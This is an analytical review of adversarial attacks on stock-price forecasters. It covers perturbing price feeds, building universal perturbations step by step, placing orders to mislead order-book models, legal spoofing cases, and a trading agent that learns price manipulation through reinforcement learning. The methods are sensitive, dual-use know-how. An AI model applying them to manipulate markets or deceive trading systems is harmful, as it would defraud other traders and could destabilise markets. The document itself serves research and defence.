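Some forecasters predict a range of possible prices instead of a single one. Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked an LSTM that reads 241 daily prices of a stock and simulates the next ten days. For each day, the network gives a mean and a standard deviation for the return. The program draws a random return from that distribution and feeds it back into the network to predict the next day. After many simulations, it averages the results to estimate the stock's return.

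The random draws make it harder to calculate a gradient. Dang-Nhu and colleagues solved this by writing each draw as

return = mean + standard deviation × z

where z is a random number that doesn't depend on the input prices. Once the program has fixed the values of z, each simulated path is an ordinary calculation with an ordinary gradient, and the attacker can average the gradients over many paths. The attack used 50 paths for each gradient. An older estimator, which does not differentiate through the individual paths, needed larger price changes to achieve the same effect.

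They measured the size of a perturbation by dividing each price change by the price, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root. A limit of 0.016 allows one price to change by 1.6%, or 100 prices to change by 0.16% each.

The tests used companies in the S&P 500 index, with test years from 1993 to 2000. In the first test, the forecaster issued a buy signal if it was confident that the expected return was above a threshold, a sell signal if it was confident that the return was below it, and no clear signal otherwise. The attacker tried to make it issue a chosen signal. With a limit of 0.1, equivalent to changing all 241 prices by about 0.64%, the attack succeeded in roughly 80% of cases in one version of the test, and Dang-Nhu and colleagues reported very similar results for the main version. The result is more relevant to live trading because this attacker did not need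 to know what each stock would do next.

The second test measured the returns of a simulated strategy that bought the ten stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short the ten with the lowest. The attack tried to reverse the ranking, and a limit of 0.016 was enough to make the strategy lose money. But the attacker could alter the data for every stock and used the actual future returns to decide which way to push each forecast. The period was also unusual, and Dang-Nhu and colleagues chose it partly because earlier research had found exceptionally high trading returns in those years. The test shows that small price changes can make a strategy lose money when the attacker knows future returns, but a live attacker would not know them and would do less well.

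### Changing the predicted trend

Luszczynski's attacks, which push a forecast up or down as the attacker chooses, work by changing its slope. Let m be the slope of the predicted prices and let t be +1 for an upward trend or −1 for a downward one. The attack minimises

c · exp(−t · d · m)

where c and d are positive constants. For an upward attack, this quantity is large when the forecast slopes down and shrinks as it turns up. The attack lowers it in small steps, as BIM does but in the opposite direction, and keeps each price within a set distance of its real value. The formula contains no future price, only the slope of the model's own forecast.

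Luszczynski tried two definitions of slope. The General Slope Attack calculates it from only the first and last predicted prices. The Least-Squares Slope Attack uses the slope of the line that best fits all the predicted prices, so it has to change the trend throughout the forecast.

Luszczynski attacked the N-HiTS model described earlier, using daily prices from May 2015 to May 2025. He tested it on the first 300 days of each of 72 stocks outside its training data, allowing price changes of up to 2% of the stock's median price. The model made overlapping 20-day forecasts, which he averaged into one 200-day series for each stock.

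| Attack | Mean absolute error | Slope between endpoints | Slope of best-fit line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.034 | 0.022 |
| FGSM | 2.57 | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| BIM | 3.38 | 0.035 | 0.024 |
| General Slope, up | 2.26 | 0.068 | 0.028 |
| General Slope, down | 2.23 | −0.0002 | 0.018 |
| Least-Squares Slope, up | 2.49 | 0.054 | 0.050 |
| Least-Squares Slope, down | 2.71 | 0.016 | −0.005 |

BIM raised the average error by 57% and left the slope almost unchanged. The upward General Slope Attack doubled the slope between the endpoints and raised the error by only 5%. A firm that monitored only forecast error would be far more likely to notice BIM, but the slope attack could do more to encourage a purchase.

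The doubling looks smaller in dollars, because a slope of 0.034 means a predicted rise of about $7 over 200 days, and the attack added roughly another $7. With a smaller limit of 0.5% on price changes, the General Slope Attack still raised the slope between the endpoints by about 30%. Luszczynski did not test whether the new slopes would have changed any trades.

The attack also adjusted all 300 days of prices together, so its change to the price on day 120 could depend on real prices from day 250, which a live attacker would not yet have. A real-time attack would need either a method that uses only the data received so far or a universal perturbation, which is a single change prepared in advance that misleads the model on many inputs.

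Luszczynski also trained a second neural network to generate complete false price histories that would make N-HiTS predict a rise. For one stock, the generated daily returns closely resembled the real ones in their spread and overall distribution, but averaged −0.10% instead of +0.06%. Over 99 days, that difference leaves the false price about 14% below the real one, and anyone with a second data source would recognise it as false. Many of the false histories rose early and then fell steeply, apparently because N-HiTS predicted a rebound after such a fall.

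### Foundation models

A time-series foundation model is a large forecaster, trained on data from many fields, that can forecast a new series without further training. If many trading firms adopted the same public model, an attacker could study a copy at leisure. Zhang and colleagues tested six such models on eight datasets on subjects such as electricity, weather, road traffic and sales.

Zhang and colleagues ran PGD for 300 steps on the four models that allowed it. On solar-power data, the error of Google's TimesFM increased by about 49 times its original value, while TimeMoE's increased by only 0.65 times. TimeMoE's error increased by 1.4 times under a black-box attack, which tries out changes and keeps those that work. They suggest that TimeMoE's design, which sends each input through only some parts of the network, interferes with the gradient calculation. A model can therefore resist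 PGD because its gradients are uninformative and still be easy to mislead by other means.

The most recent values in the input were usually the most vulnerable. A longer history improved the forecasts on clean data but also gave the attacker more values to change. In one test, extending the history from 128 to 512 values raised the error under PGD more than sevenfold.

None of the eight datasets contained share prices, and no comparable test on share prices appears to have been published by late 2026. The very large increases in error may not carry over. Solar power follows a daily cycle that a good model can predict closely, so the original error is small and an attack can multiply it many times. Share-price forecasts start with much larger errors relative to the price movements, which leaves less room to multiply them.

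## Tampering with the price feed in real time

In a live market, by the time an attacker has calculated a perturbation for the last 25 minutes of prices, new prices have arrived and the perturbation no longer fits. The attacker also can't tell in advance which forecasts will be wrong without tampering and are best left alone.

Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020), in *When Bots Take Over the Stock Market*, an early version of their 2021 paper, describe an attack that requires knowing neither the coming prices nor the correct forecast. The attacker prepares one pattern of small price changes in advance and adds it to whatever prices arrive. The pattern pushes every forecast towards one chosen answer, such as "up", whether or not that answer is right.

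Such a pattern is a universal perturbation. Goldblum and colleagues build theirs from orders placed on the exchange, but here the attacker alters the price data on its way to the trading system. *TradeTrap* (2025) describes a similar interception attack on trading agents built on language models.

### Why one pattern can work on many inputs

The same change to a linear forecaster's inputs always moves its score by the same amount, whatever the inputs are. In the five-day example above, the FGSM pattern lowers every score by 0.15, so it flips every "up" forecast with a score below 0.15. If a neural network responds in roughly the same way to most inputs, a single pattern can also push most of its forecasts in the same direction.

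Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found such patterns for image classifiers. Adding one barely visible pattern changed the label of 78% to 94% of new images, depending on the network. Their algorithm goes through sample images one at a time. When the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that gives the image any other label, adds it to the pattern, and shrinks the pattern if it has grown too large.

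Nehemya and colleagues changed this method to aim for one particular label. They also made it faster by running it on batches of examples instead of single ones.

### Building the pattern

The attacker first chooses a set of past price windows, a target label, a maximum size for the pattern and a minimum targeted fooling rate. The targeted fooling rate is the share of inputs for which the attacked model outputs the label the attacker chose. The algorithm then runs as follows:

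1. Start with a pattern of zeros, one for each minute in the window, and divide the past windows into batches.
2. Add the pattern to every window in a batch and measure the targeted fooling rate. If it has reached the minimum, go on to the next batch.
3. If it has not, search for the smallest extra change that brings the batch up to the minimum.
4. Add that change to the pattern. If the pattern now exceeds the maximum size, shrink it to fit.
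5. Keep going through the batches until the rate for all the windows together reaches the minimum.

The search in step 3 uses a targeted form of BIM. In outline, each small step is

next v = v − a · sign(gradient of the loss for the target label)

where v is the pattern and a is the step size. The minus sign replaces the plus sign of an ordinary attack because the attacker wants the model to find the target label more likely, which means making its loss smaller.

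The size of a pattern is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. With a limit of 25 cents, the attacker could move all 25 closing prices by 5 cents each, or move a single price by 25 cents. If an update brings the size to 40 cents, step 4, called projection, multiplies every change by 25/40. Shrinking the changes can undo some of the progress on the latest batch, so the algorithm may need several passes. It may never finish, because it's possible that no pattern within the size limit reaches the minimum rate, so an attacker would have to cap the number of passes.

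The past outcomes play only a small part. Nehemya and colleagues built the pattern from equal numbers of rises and falls so that it would also work on windows for which "down" was a reasonable label. They let the attacker change only the closing prices, which they describe as the most significant raw input for many forecasters. They used TensorFlow, a library that can calculate gradients automatically, to write the code that turns prices into the 17 features, so an attack can trace each price's effect on the forecast.

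### The experiment

Nehemya and colleagues used one-minute records for stocks in the S&P 500. They trained the three networks on about four months of records, up to 1 January 2018, and the networks were right about two-thirds of the time on clean data. The attack used 120 windows of 25 minutes, 40 from each trading day between 2 and 4 January. They then tested it on six later weeks, using 200 windows from each week, 100 that preceded a rise and 100 that preceded a fall.

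The main test covered Google, Amazon, BlackRock, IBM and Apple, with a separate pattern for each stock and network. Every pattern was designed to produce an "up" forecast. The table gives the percentage of "up" forecasts, averaged over the five stocks.

| Data | Multilayer network | 1-D CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, week 1 (from 5 January) | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.1 |
| Attacked, week 2 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 97.6 |
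| Attacked, week 3 | 97.3 | 96.6 | 96.8 |
| Attacked, week 4 | 96.1 | 96.8 | 96.4 |
| Attacked, week 5 (2–8 February) | 79.7 | 78.4 | 80.7 |
| Attacked, week 6 | 88.4 | 85.6 | 89.0 |
| **Attacked, average** | **93.1** | **92.4** | **93.3** |
| Random changes of equal size, average | 53.4 | 53.4 | 52.4 |
| Clean, average | 51.9 | 51.7 | 50.7 |

The patterns changed the closing price by an average of 0.02% to 0.03%, or about 4 cents on a $150 share. In a second test, Nehemya and colleagues compared five stocks in each of three price ranges. The average targeted fooling rate was 93.9% for shares priced at $100 to $200, 89.6% for those at $400 to $650 and 91.4% for those above $900. The attack therefore works across price levels, at least above $100. On a $20 share, a 0.025% change would be half a cent, but US exchanges normally quote such shares in whole cents.

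These changes are tiny compared with the share price but not compared with the movements the networks read. The networks read the slope of the price trend in each five-minute block. A $200 share with an annual volatility of 20% typically moves about 0.06% in a minute, and its trend within a block typically rises or falls by 6 or 7 cents a minute. An attacker who lowers the first two closing prices in a block by 5 cents and raises the last two by 5 cents adds 3 cents a minute to the slope, nearly half the typical value. The attacker can do this in all five blocks at once.

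### How much control the attacker gains

Directional accuracy would understate this attack. On a test set with equal numbers of rises and falls, a forecaster that always predicts "up" scores 50%, and one that predicts "up" 93% of the time scores between 43% and 57%. The attacker was choosing nearly every forecast, but someone who saw only that accuracy had fallen from 67% to about 50% might conclude that the attack had reduced the forecaster to guessing.

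The targeted fooling rate, by contrast, overstates the attack's effect, because the networks already predicted "up" for about 51% of the clean windows. A stricter measure is the share of "down" forecasts that the attack turned into "up", which was about 85% over the six weeks and about 60% in the week of 2–8 February.

Random changes of the same size moved the average rate by less than two percentage points, but they still affected individual forecasts. Nehemya and colleagues report an "untargeted fooling rate" that averaged 15% to 17% under random changes and 41% to 43% under attack. They define it as the share of wrong forecasts, but it is more likely to be the share of forecasts that changed, since the networks were wrong about a third of the time even on clean data. The rate under attack also almost exactly matches the rise in "up" forecasts.

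On that reading, random noise flipped about one forecast in six, but roughly as many went from "up" to "down" as the other way, so the number of each hardly changed. The attack flipped about two and a half times as many, nearly all in the direction the attacker wanted. This difference is good evidence that the calculated pattern matters. The noise result also shows that the forecasting models were fragile even without an attack.

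### Why the attack weakened

The attack was strongest in the first week and weaker in every later one. Nehemya and colleagues expected some decline, since a pattern should work best on data from around the same time as the windows used to build it. They attribute the attack's sharp weakening in the fifth week to heavy falls in the stock market, which would make it harder to get a model to predict a price rise.

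Random noise also became less effective, flipping 22% to 26% of forecasts in the first week but only 7% to 11% in the fifth. Since random noise can't go out of date, this suggests another cause. Prices probably moved much more from minute to minute during the market fall, so a change of a few cents altered the features proportionally less. The explanation based on falling prices seems less likely, because the networks' forecasts on unaltered data were still "up" about half the time in the fifth week.

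Volatility can't be the whole explanation either. In the sixth week noise still flipped only 7% to 10% of forecasts, but the targeted fooling rate recovered to between 86% and 89%. Nehemya and colleagues tested only patterns aimed at "up". A pattern aimed at "down" would help separate the two causes. If falling prices were the cause, it should have worked unusually well in the fifth week, whereas high volatility would have weakened it too.

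An attacker could respond to a decline by building a new pattern from recent data or by allowing larger changes. Larger changes might also attract less notice in a volatile market.

### Transfer between the three networks

Nehemya and colleagues also tested a black-box attack, in which they built a pattern on one network and used it against the other two. The pattern seemed to work almost as well on those two as on the original, with targeted fooling rates of 94.3% to 95.0% on IBM shares and 93.2% to 94.6% on Apple shares.

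Universal perturbations for images transferred less well. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a pattern made for one network on another, it changed the label of 39% to 74% of the images. These figures have a different baseline, because a pattern with no effect would score close to zero on images but about 50% on prices. But even if half of the forecasts would have been "up" anyway, the 94% figure means the price patterns turned almost nine in ten "down" forecasts into "up".

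The attack most likely transferred so well between the three stock forecasters because they used the same 17 features, computed in the same way, and were trained on the same data to predict the same five-minute movement. A pattern that steepens the trend in a five-minute block alters the same feature by the same amount in all three. Nehemya and colleagues also attribute the high transfer to this shared preprocessing.

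The only thing the attacker in this test didn't know was the network's architecture. Against a real firm, the attacker would also have to guess which features it uses, how long its blocks are and how far ahead it predicts. The order-book features common among high-frequency traders might barely change when closing prices are altered. No test gave the substitute and the target different features, so nobody knows how far the rate would fall. The published rates are more relevant to people who run the same open-source trading program. Nehemya and colleagues worry especially about this group, because few such programs are available and inexperienced traders may copy them.

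### From separate windows to a continuous feed

The experiment tested each 25-minute window separately, so it avoided the conflict between overlapping windows that Su and colleagues studied. In a live system that forecasts every minute, the same price would fall at a different position in each overlapping window, and the pattern would require a different change to it each time. Changing every price by the same amount would avoid the conflict, but it would only shift all the prices by a few cents and leave the trends unchanged.

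A pattern that repeats every five minutes could work better. Changes of −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2 cents raise the slope of a five-minute block by 1 cent a minute. If the system makes a forecast every five minutes, and its blocks begin where the pattern begins, the slope of every block in every window rises by that amount. If it makes a forecast every minute, the blocks usually begin partway through the pattern. Out of every five forecasts, the slope rises by 1 cent a minute in one, is unchanged in two, and falls by half a cent a minute in two. The attacker would therefore have to know the system's timing as well as its features.

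An attacker who controls a feed of one-minute prices may not need to prepare a pattern in advance. A small network's gradient takes far less than a minute to calculate, so the attacker could compute a new change for each price as it arrives and pass on the altered price with little delay. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues attacked their electricity forecaster this way, using only a rolling store of recent readings. The method requires the forecaster's weights or a good substitute for them, and much faster trading would leave no time for the calculation.

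The altered records must also be consistent. When a minute's closing price is also its highest, an attacker who raises the closing price has to raise the high as well. Nehemya and colleagues argue that changes this small would look like ordinary fluctuations. In the 2021 version of their paper, they also test detectors and retraining as defences.

### No measured trading loss

Nehemya and colleagues assumed that an attacker who controls the forecaster also controls the system around it, and they did not simulate a trading account. They warn that false data sent to many systems could set off a chain reaction across the market, but they did not model one.

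Constant "up" forecasts might not ruin the victim. A system that buys on every forecast holds the stock, so it gains if the stock rises. If rises and falls are equally common and equally large, it breaks even before trading costs. It loses the profit good forecasts would have made and may pay more in trading costs, but the attacker has not steered it into especially bad trades. Risk limits may also stop it from buying more after the first few signals.

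The attacker could do more harm by choosing when to switch the pattern on, for instance after buying shares to sell to the misled system, but the experiment did not test this. Apruzzese and Rizvani altered a feed for only one day at a time, but they did measure the effects on the trading account.

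## Influencing a forecaster by placing real orders

An attacker with a trading account can influence a forecaster without intercepting its price feed, because exchanges publish their order books and any trader's order becomes part of the data that other traders' models use. Hofweber and colleagues call an adversarial example "realized" when someone changes the world itself instead of a copy of the data. They compare realized examples to a pair of glasses with coloured patches that made a facial-recognition model mistake the researcher wearing them for an actress.

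### How one order changes the data

A limit order is an offer to buy shares at or below a stated price, or to sell them at or above one. If nobody accepts the price, the order waits in the book until it fills or the trader cancels it. The exchange shows how many shares are waiting at each price but not who placed the orders. Orders at the same price usually fill in order of arrival. A very small book might look like this:

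| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.02 | 200 |
| Sell | $10.01 | 300 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 300 |
| Buy | $9.98 | 200 |

Traders use the order book to predict where the price will go. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) explain that traders interpret a surplus of buy orders as a sign that more investors want to buy, and the price rises. Spoofing can mislead only traders who use the book this way. Gu et al. (2024) simulated spoofing in a market where some traders predict prices from the book and others ignore it.

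The forecasters that Goldblum and colleagues attacked reduce each snapshot of the book to one number, the size-weighted average (SWA). It is the average of the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices, with each price weighted by the number of shares waiting there. For the small book above, it is

(300 × 9.99 + 200 × 9.98 + 300 × 10.01 + 200 × 10.02) / 1,000 = $10.00

If an attacker adds s shares at price p to a book that holds N shares, the average changes by

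s × (p − SWA) / (N + s)

Offering 100 more shares at $10.02 raises the average by 0.18 cents, compared with 0.09 cents at $10.01. The higher offer is also less likely to fill because it is further from the middle of the book, which suits an attacker who doesn't want to trade.

A new sell order raises the SWA, because selling prices are above the average, even though an extra seller normally signals that the price will fall. A model can still make sensible forecasts from the SWA because it learns in training what usually follows each movement.

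### The attack on Ford, General Electric and Nvidia forecasts

Goldblum and colleagues used Nasdaq order books from September and October 2019, taking one month of data for each stock and only the first hour of each trading day. They recorded the SWA every hundredth of a second, so one minute of data gave a forecaster 6,000 inputs. For each stock, they trained a linear model, a multilayer network and an LSTM to predict whether the SWA would rise, fall or stay roughly level over the next ten seconds.

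With three roughly equal classes, guessing scores 33.3%. The nine models scored between 34.2% and 37.1%, and Goldblum and colleagues note that profitable models typically beat simple baselines by only a few percentage points. Their estimated standard error of about half a point is probably too low, because they drew 10,000 one-minute test windows from only four hours of trading. Each moment appears in about 40 windows on average, so the windows are far from independent. The weakest models may have been no better than guessing.

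An order stays in the book after the attacker places it, so it affects more than one snapshot. The attack therefore needs a simulation of the market, which adds each of the attacker's orders to every later snapshot that includes its price. Once a transaction takes place at that price, the simulation treats the order as filled and removes it. The simulation also has to track each order by its dollar price rather than its rank, since the third-best selling price at one moment may be the fifth-best a second later. The attacker can calculate gradients through all these steps to measure how each order affects the forecast and find the orders that would do the most damage.

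The search takes up to 200 steps of random size along that gradient. It stops when the forecast becomes wrong or when filling every order would require more than $100,000. The attacker can only add whole shares at the ten best prices on each side, so the search rounds even a planned order of 0.05 shares up to one share.

| Stock | Model | Accuracy (%) | Change with random orders (points) | Change under attack (points) | Average capital |
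|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.7 | −0.3 | −18.0 | $26,808 |
| Ford | Multilayer | 36.6 | −3.4 | −29.3 | $24,055 |
| Ford | LSTM | 36.4 | −0.9 | −14.6 | $10,340 |
| General Electric | Linear | 36.4 | −1.4 | −16.9 | $34,513 |
| General Electric | Multilayer | 36.9 | −3.2 | −27.0 | $23,853 |
| General Electric | LSTM | 35.7 | −2.6 | −15.1 | $12,580 |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.2 | +3.3 | −5.2 | $53,805 |
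| Nvidia | Multilayer | 35.7 | −1.3 | −8.1 | $49,556 |
| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.1 | −1.2 | −1.6 | $5,327 |

On Ford and General Electric, the attack cut accuracy by 15 to 29 points with orders that made up less than 1% of the shares on the book. Random orders worth more than $2 million cut it by at most 3.4 points. These results separate the attack's effect from that of noise much more clearly than most studies of price forecasters do, and they show that the models are specifically vulnerable to particular patterns of orders.

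The capital figures understate the cost of attacking the LSTMs because they average only the successful attacks. The attack changed only about 40% of the LSTMs' correct forecasts on Ford and General Electric, compared with 73% to 80% for the multilayer networks, and the LSTM forecasts that did change were presumably the easiest to change.

Nvidia was much harder to attack than Ford. Its shares cost about $180, compared with about $9 for Ford, so the $100,000 limit covered only about 550 Nvidia shares but about 11,000 Ford shares. The gradient tends to spread tiny changes across many prices and moments, but each change has to be at least one share. Nvidia also had about a fifth of Ford's trading volume. With fewer shares in the book, each added share moved the average more, so the attacker couldn't make fine adjustments. Goldblum and colleagues suspect that forecasts for expensive, less heavily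 traded shares are more robust, at least when the forecaster uses only the SWA. Part of the difference may come from their method, though, which rounds to whole shares at the end. A search designed for whole shares from the start might do better.

### A sequence of orders prepared in advance

Goldblum and colleagues don't regard this first attack as a real threat because it assumes that the attacker knows what the price will do next, can see the whole minute of data before placing the first order, and has the victim's model.

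Their second attack does without all three advantages by using a universal perturbation, here a fixed sequence of orders. The attacker trains a substitute model and searches for one sequence that pushes that model's forecasts towards a chosen answer across many past minutes. The sequence specifies how many shares to add at each moment and how many levels from the best price to place them, so it doesn't depend on the stock's current price. The search also penalizes orders that are large relative to the order book.

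Goldblum and colleagues tested the sequences on new Ford data and measured how many inputs each sequence moved to the target class. They counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly and that didn't already belong to that class.

| Sequence built on | Linear model fooled | Multilayer network fooled | LSTM fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 9.5% | 23.8% | 31.2% |
| Multilayer network | 11.9% | 36.1% | 40.5% |

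The LSTM was the hardest model to attack directly. Goldblum and colleagues built both sequences on other models, yet the sequences fooled the LSTM most often. They infer that the direct attack missed this weakness because the LSTM's gradients are uninformative. Zhang and colleagues suspected something similar of the foundation model TimeMoE.

The attack did less damage than its 40% rate suggests, because few inputs were eligible. The LSTM got about 36 forecasts in 100 right. If a third of those were already in the target class, 24 were eligible, and the sequence changed about 10 of those forecasts. It probably also changed forecasts that were already wrong, which could also lead to trades, but Goldblum and colleagues don't report how many. They also give no random-order baseline for this test.

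Penalizing the size of the attacker's orders shrank them much more than it reduced the attack's success. In one comparison, a sequence of orders without the penalty fooled a model on 157 of 341 eligible inputs and amounted to 3.8% of the shares on the book. A sequence with the penalty fooled it on 123 inputs with less than a quarter of that amount.

People can partly interpret the sequences. To produce a "down" forecast, the attacker places sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. Goldblum and colleagues describe this in one place as imitating downward momentum and in another as making the model predict a return to the average. The second description fits the arithmetic of the SWA better, because the last sell orders push the SWA up and the model predicts that it will come back down.

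### Timing, unwanted trades and other traders' reactions

An attacker who uses a prepared sequence doesn't have to calculate anything during the attack, but still has to place every order a set number of levels from the best price, which may move while the order is on its way to the exchange. The sequence must also line up with the victim's window, like the patterns that Nehemya and colleagues added to a price feed. Goldblum and colleagues tested the sequence only in the position they had built it for.

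Unwanted trades seem to be a smaller problem. Goldblum and colleagues estimate that their first attack cost less than $1 on average, because few orders filled within the minute and the price then moved in the attacker's favour about as often as against it. This estimate excludes fees, and a single attack could lose far more than the average. However, their simulation probably fills too many orders, because it fills the attacker's whole order as soon as anyone trades at that price, whereas on a real exchange earlier orders at that price are filled first.

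The most serious gap is that historical data can't show how other traders would react to the attacker's orders. They might see an extra sell order and lower their own prices, which could help the attacker or spoil the sequence. *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) simulates a market in which one participant does react. The market contains 40 investors and a market maker, a trader that continually offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. The market maker raises both prices when the order book has more shares on the buying side and lowers them when it has more on the selling side.

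Without access to this rule, Miot's adversary trains a logistic regression on the order book to predict the next price movement, then uses FGSM to find which quantities to raise or lower. It can't remove other traders' orders, so when FGSM indicates a lower quantity on one side, it adds an order to the other side. Each order is for one lot (a standard unit of trading), at price levels that hold between 4 and 19 lots on average. Miot compared this adversary with one that chose the directions at random, running a million trading rounds for each version of the market.

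| | Market maker's average profit | Market maker's median profit |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 177,000 | 54,000 |
| Random orders | 71% of that | 95% of that |
| Adversarial orders | 67% of that | 92% of that |

Most of the damage to the market maker came simply from having another trader place small orders. Calculating where to place them added only three or four points. The adversary also lost money, about 50,000 on average, while the investors benefited from the attack, with their average loss falling from about 4,000 to about 2,000.

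Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a neural network on order data from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It estimates how a new order changes the probabilities of the next price movements, taking account of the order's size and its distance from the best price. They used it to estimate the profit a spoofer could expect from each order, allowing for fees and the risk that the false order would fill. By this estimate, a spoofer could have profited from 31% of large orders. The traders who placed those orders were not necessarily spoofing, and the share might be quite different for stocks. But the result suggests that other traders' reactions often help a manipulator, at least on that exchange.

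### How the attack compares with spoofing

A spoofer who wants to sell at a higher price places a genuine sell order slightly above the market. He then posts large buy orders that he doesn't want filled. Other traders see what looks like demand and raise their prices, someone fills his sell order, and he cancels the buy orders. The futures trader Michael Coscia automated this cycle so that it took a fraction of a second.

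Goldblum and colleagues call spoofing a hand-made adversarial perturbation, and found that their attack, like spoofers, concentrated its orders at the edges of the book. Under the SWA formula, orders there move the average most. But a spoofer's orders have to be large enough to influence other traders, while the attack's orders in one of their examples were too small for a person to notice. The simulated attacker also never cancels an order, unlike a spoofer.

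That last difference could matter legally. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. The Act made spoofing a crime in the commodities and futures markets (*Detecting spoofing in high frequency trading using machine learning techniques*, 2024). In 2015, a US jury convicted Coscia in the first criminal trial under that ban. For shares, the SEC and prosecutors rely on older, broader bans on manipulation and fraud, which don't depend on cancelling orders but normally require proof of intent. An attacker who left small orders in the book to mislead a share forecaster would probably face those laws.

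EU law puts more weight on an order's effect. The Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and orders that hold a price at an artificial level. It expressly includes algorithmic and high-frequency strategies. A trader can defend an order by showing that it had a legitimate reason and followed a practice that the national regulator has accepted.

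In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law sets no minimum duration for an artificial price. The case, decided under the directive that preceded the current regulation, concerned a trader who had pushed a share down to €73 for one second and bought 4,350 shares in that second. The price soon settled at €80.15.

### The Norwegian day traders

Two Norwegian day traders exploited a real trading program just by trading with it. Norway's Supreme Court describes their case in its judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012). The program belonged to Timber Hill, a unit of the US firm Interactive Brokers according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*, and acted as a market maker in three thinly traded shares on the Oslo exchange. The two men, who didn't know each other, each noticed that the program raised both its buying and selling prices after every purchase,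 however few shares the buyer took.

They exploited this in three stages. Suppose the program offers to buy at 100 kroner and sell at 101, and moves both prices by half a krone after each trade. A trader first buys 1,000 shares at 101. He then makes five purchases of ten shares each, which raise the program's buying price to 103. Finally, he sells all 1,050 shares back. If the program buys them all in one trade, he gains about 2,000 kroner before fees. The traders also used the method in reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price. They completed each sequence within a few minutes because another trader's order could disrupt it.

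Prosecutors charged the two men with manipulating the market between November 2007 and March 2008, one in 42 cases and the other in 30. The first made a gross gain of 243,000 kroner and the second 156,442. The exchange's surveillance system raised several alarms, and one day the exchange halted trading in a share because its price was swinging so widely. A district court gave the men suspended prison sentences in 2010. An appeal court acquitted them the next year, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

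All five judges agreed that the trades fell within the wording of the ban on manipulation, but the majority acquitted the men under an unwritten exception for conduct that the law was not meant to punish. Judge Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, reached that conclusion with doubt. She gave weight to the experts' view that the market accepted such trading, the men's openness, and the small potential for harm. She was also reluctant to make it a crime for investors to adapt to another firm's programmed behaviour, since a firm may decide that an imperfect program costs less than a better one.

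The minority replied that the men had created artificial prices purely to profit from them. Judge Tønder wrote that they should have told the regulator about the flaw instead of exploiting it for months. He noted that a human trader would soon have noticed the losses, whereas the program kept trading. The acquittal gives other attackers little legal protection, because it depended on the details of the case and on an exception in Norwegian law.

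The men made money, while Miot's adversary lost it, because their victim was also their counterparty in nearly every trade, so its losses were their gains. They also didn't need a gradient, because the program followed a fixed rule that anyone could discover by watching its prices. A neural network's response to an order would be much harder to work out by hand.

### Could misled forecasters crash a market?

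Hofweber and colleagues argue that real trades could do far more damage if many firms' forecasters made the same mistake at once. They call their scenario the Black Tuesday attack, after the crash of 1929. A hostile state or a large company makes small changes to the prices of selected stocks, which cause forecasting models to predict a steep fall in a whole index such as the Nasdaq. Firms sell, the index falls as predicted, and more firms sell in response. Hofweber and colleagues ran no experiment. Their argument combines earlier results, and some of its steps are much better supported than others.

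| Step | Support | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Train a substitute model that forecasts the index | Price histories and some forecasting models are public | The model can give a confident forecast of a steep fall |
| Identify stocks that the attacker can afford to move | Thinly traded stocks are easier to move | Enough of these stocks influence the forecast |
| Calculate changes to those stocks alone | Researchers have fooled image classifiers by changing a few pixels | The same works on an index forecaster |
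| Trade until real prices match the plan | Goldblum and colleagues simulated the effect of added orders | The attacker can control real prices while others trade |
| Mislead the models that firms use | Attacks transferred between forecasters in several experiments | Firms' models have similar enough inputs and time horizons |
| Start a wave of selling | The firms' forecasts influence their trades | Enough firms sell, and few buyers step in |

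The fourth step is weaker than Hofweber and colleagues suggest. They cite Goldblum and colleagues as evidence that an attacker could bring about the planned prices, but the attacker in that study changed only the number of shares waiting at each price, and the simulation left the prices unchanged. Nehemya and colleagues did change prices, but by altering a data feed. Neither study shows that someone can move the prices of a group of real stocks to precise targets by trading.

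Other traders can also undo the attacker's change by buying a stock they think has become too cheap. If the plan covers ten time steps, the stocks that the attacker leaves alone may have moved too far by the sixth for the plan to work. Hofweber and colleagues accept this and suggest that the attacker could recalculate at each step or use a universal perturbation, though they know of no adequate study of either approach in this setting. They also argue that success doesn't have to be certain, since an attacker can keep trying. But each attempt costs money and leaves trading records.

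The last step is an assumption about people and firms as much as about models. Many firms forecast only the next few seconds or minutes, and their systems often limit how much they can sell. Bargain hunters may buy as prices fall. US exchanges also halt all share trading, normally for 15 minutes, if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. After the false tweet about the White House in 2013, the market fell for only three minutes. Hofweber and colleagues reply that a crash of this kind might last longer, because there would be no false report to correct and the models' forecasts would look accurate. Their point is fair, but it applies only once a large fall is under way.

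They consider an attack on a single company more likely because it requires fewer trades and the attacker could profit by shorting the company's shares beforehand. They don't know whether that profit would cover the cost of moving the prices.

### Models that learn to exploit other traders

A trading model might also discover manipulation by itself. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained an agent by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and learns from the rewards. The agent traded one asset in a simulated market and had to start and finish each round of 21 trading steps with no holdings. In this market, a trade of v units moves the price permanently by

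0.0001 × |v|^0.1

upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale. A purchase of 15 units therefore moves the price only about 1.3 times as much as a purchase of one unit. This is close to the flaw in Timber Hill's program, which raised its prices after every purchase regardless of size. It allows a trader to push the price up with small purchases and then sell in larger amounts that bring it down by less.

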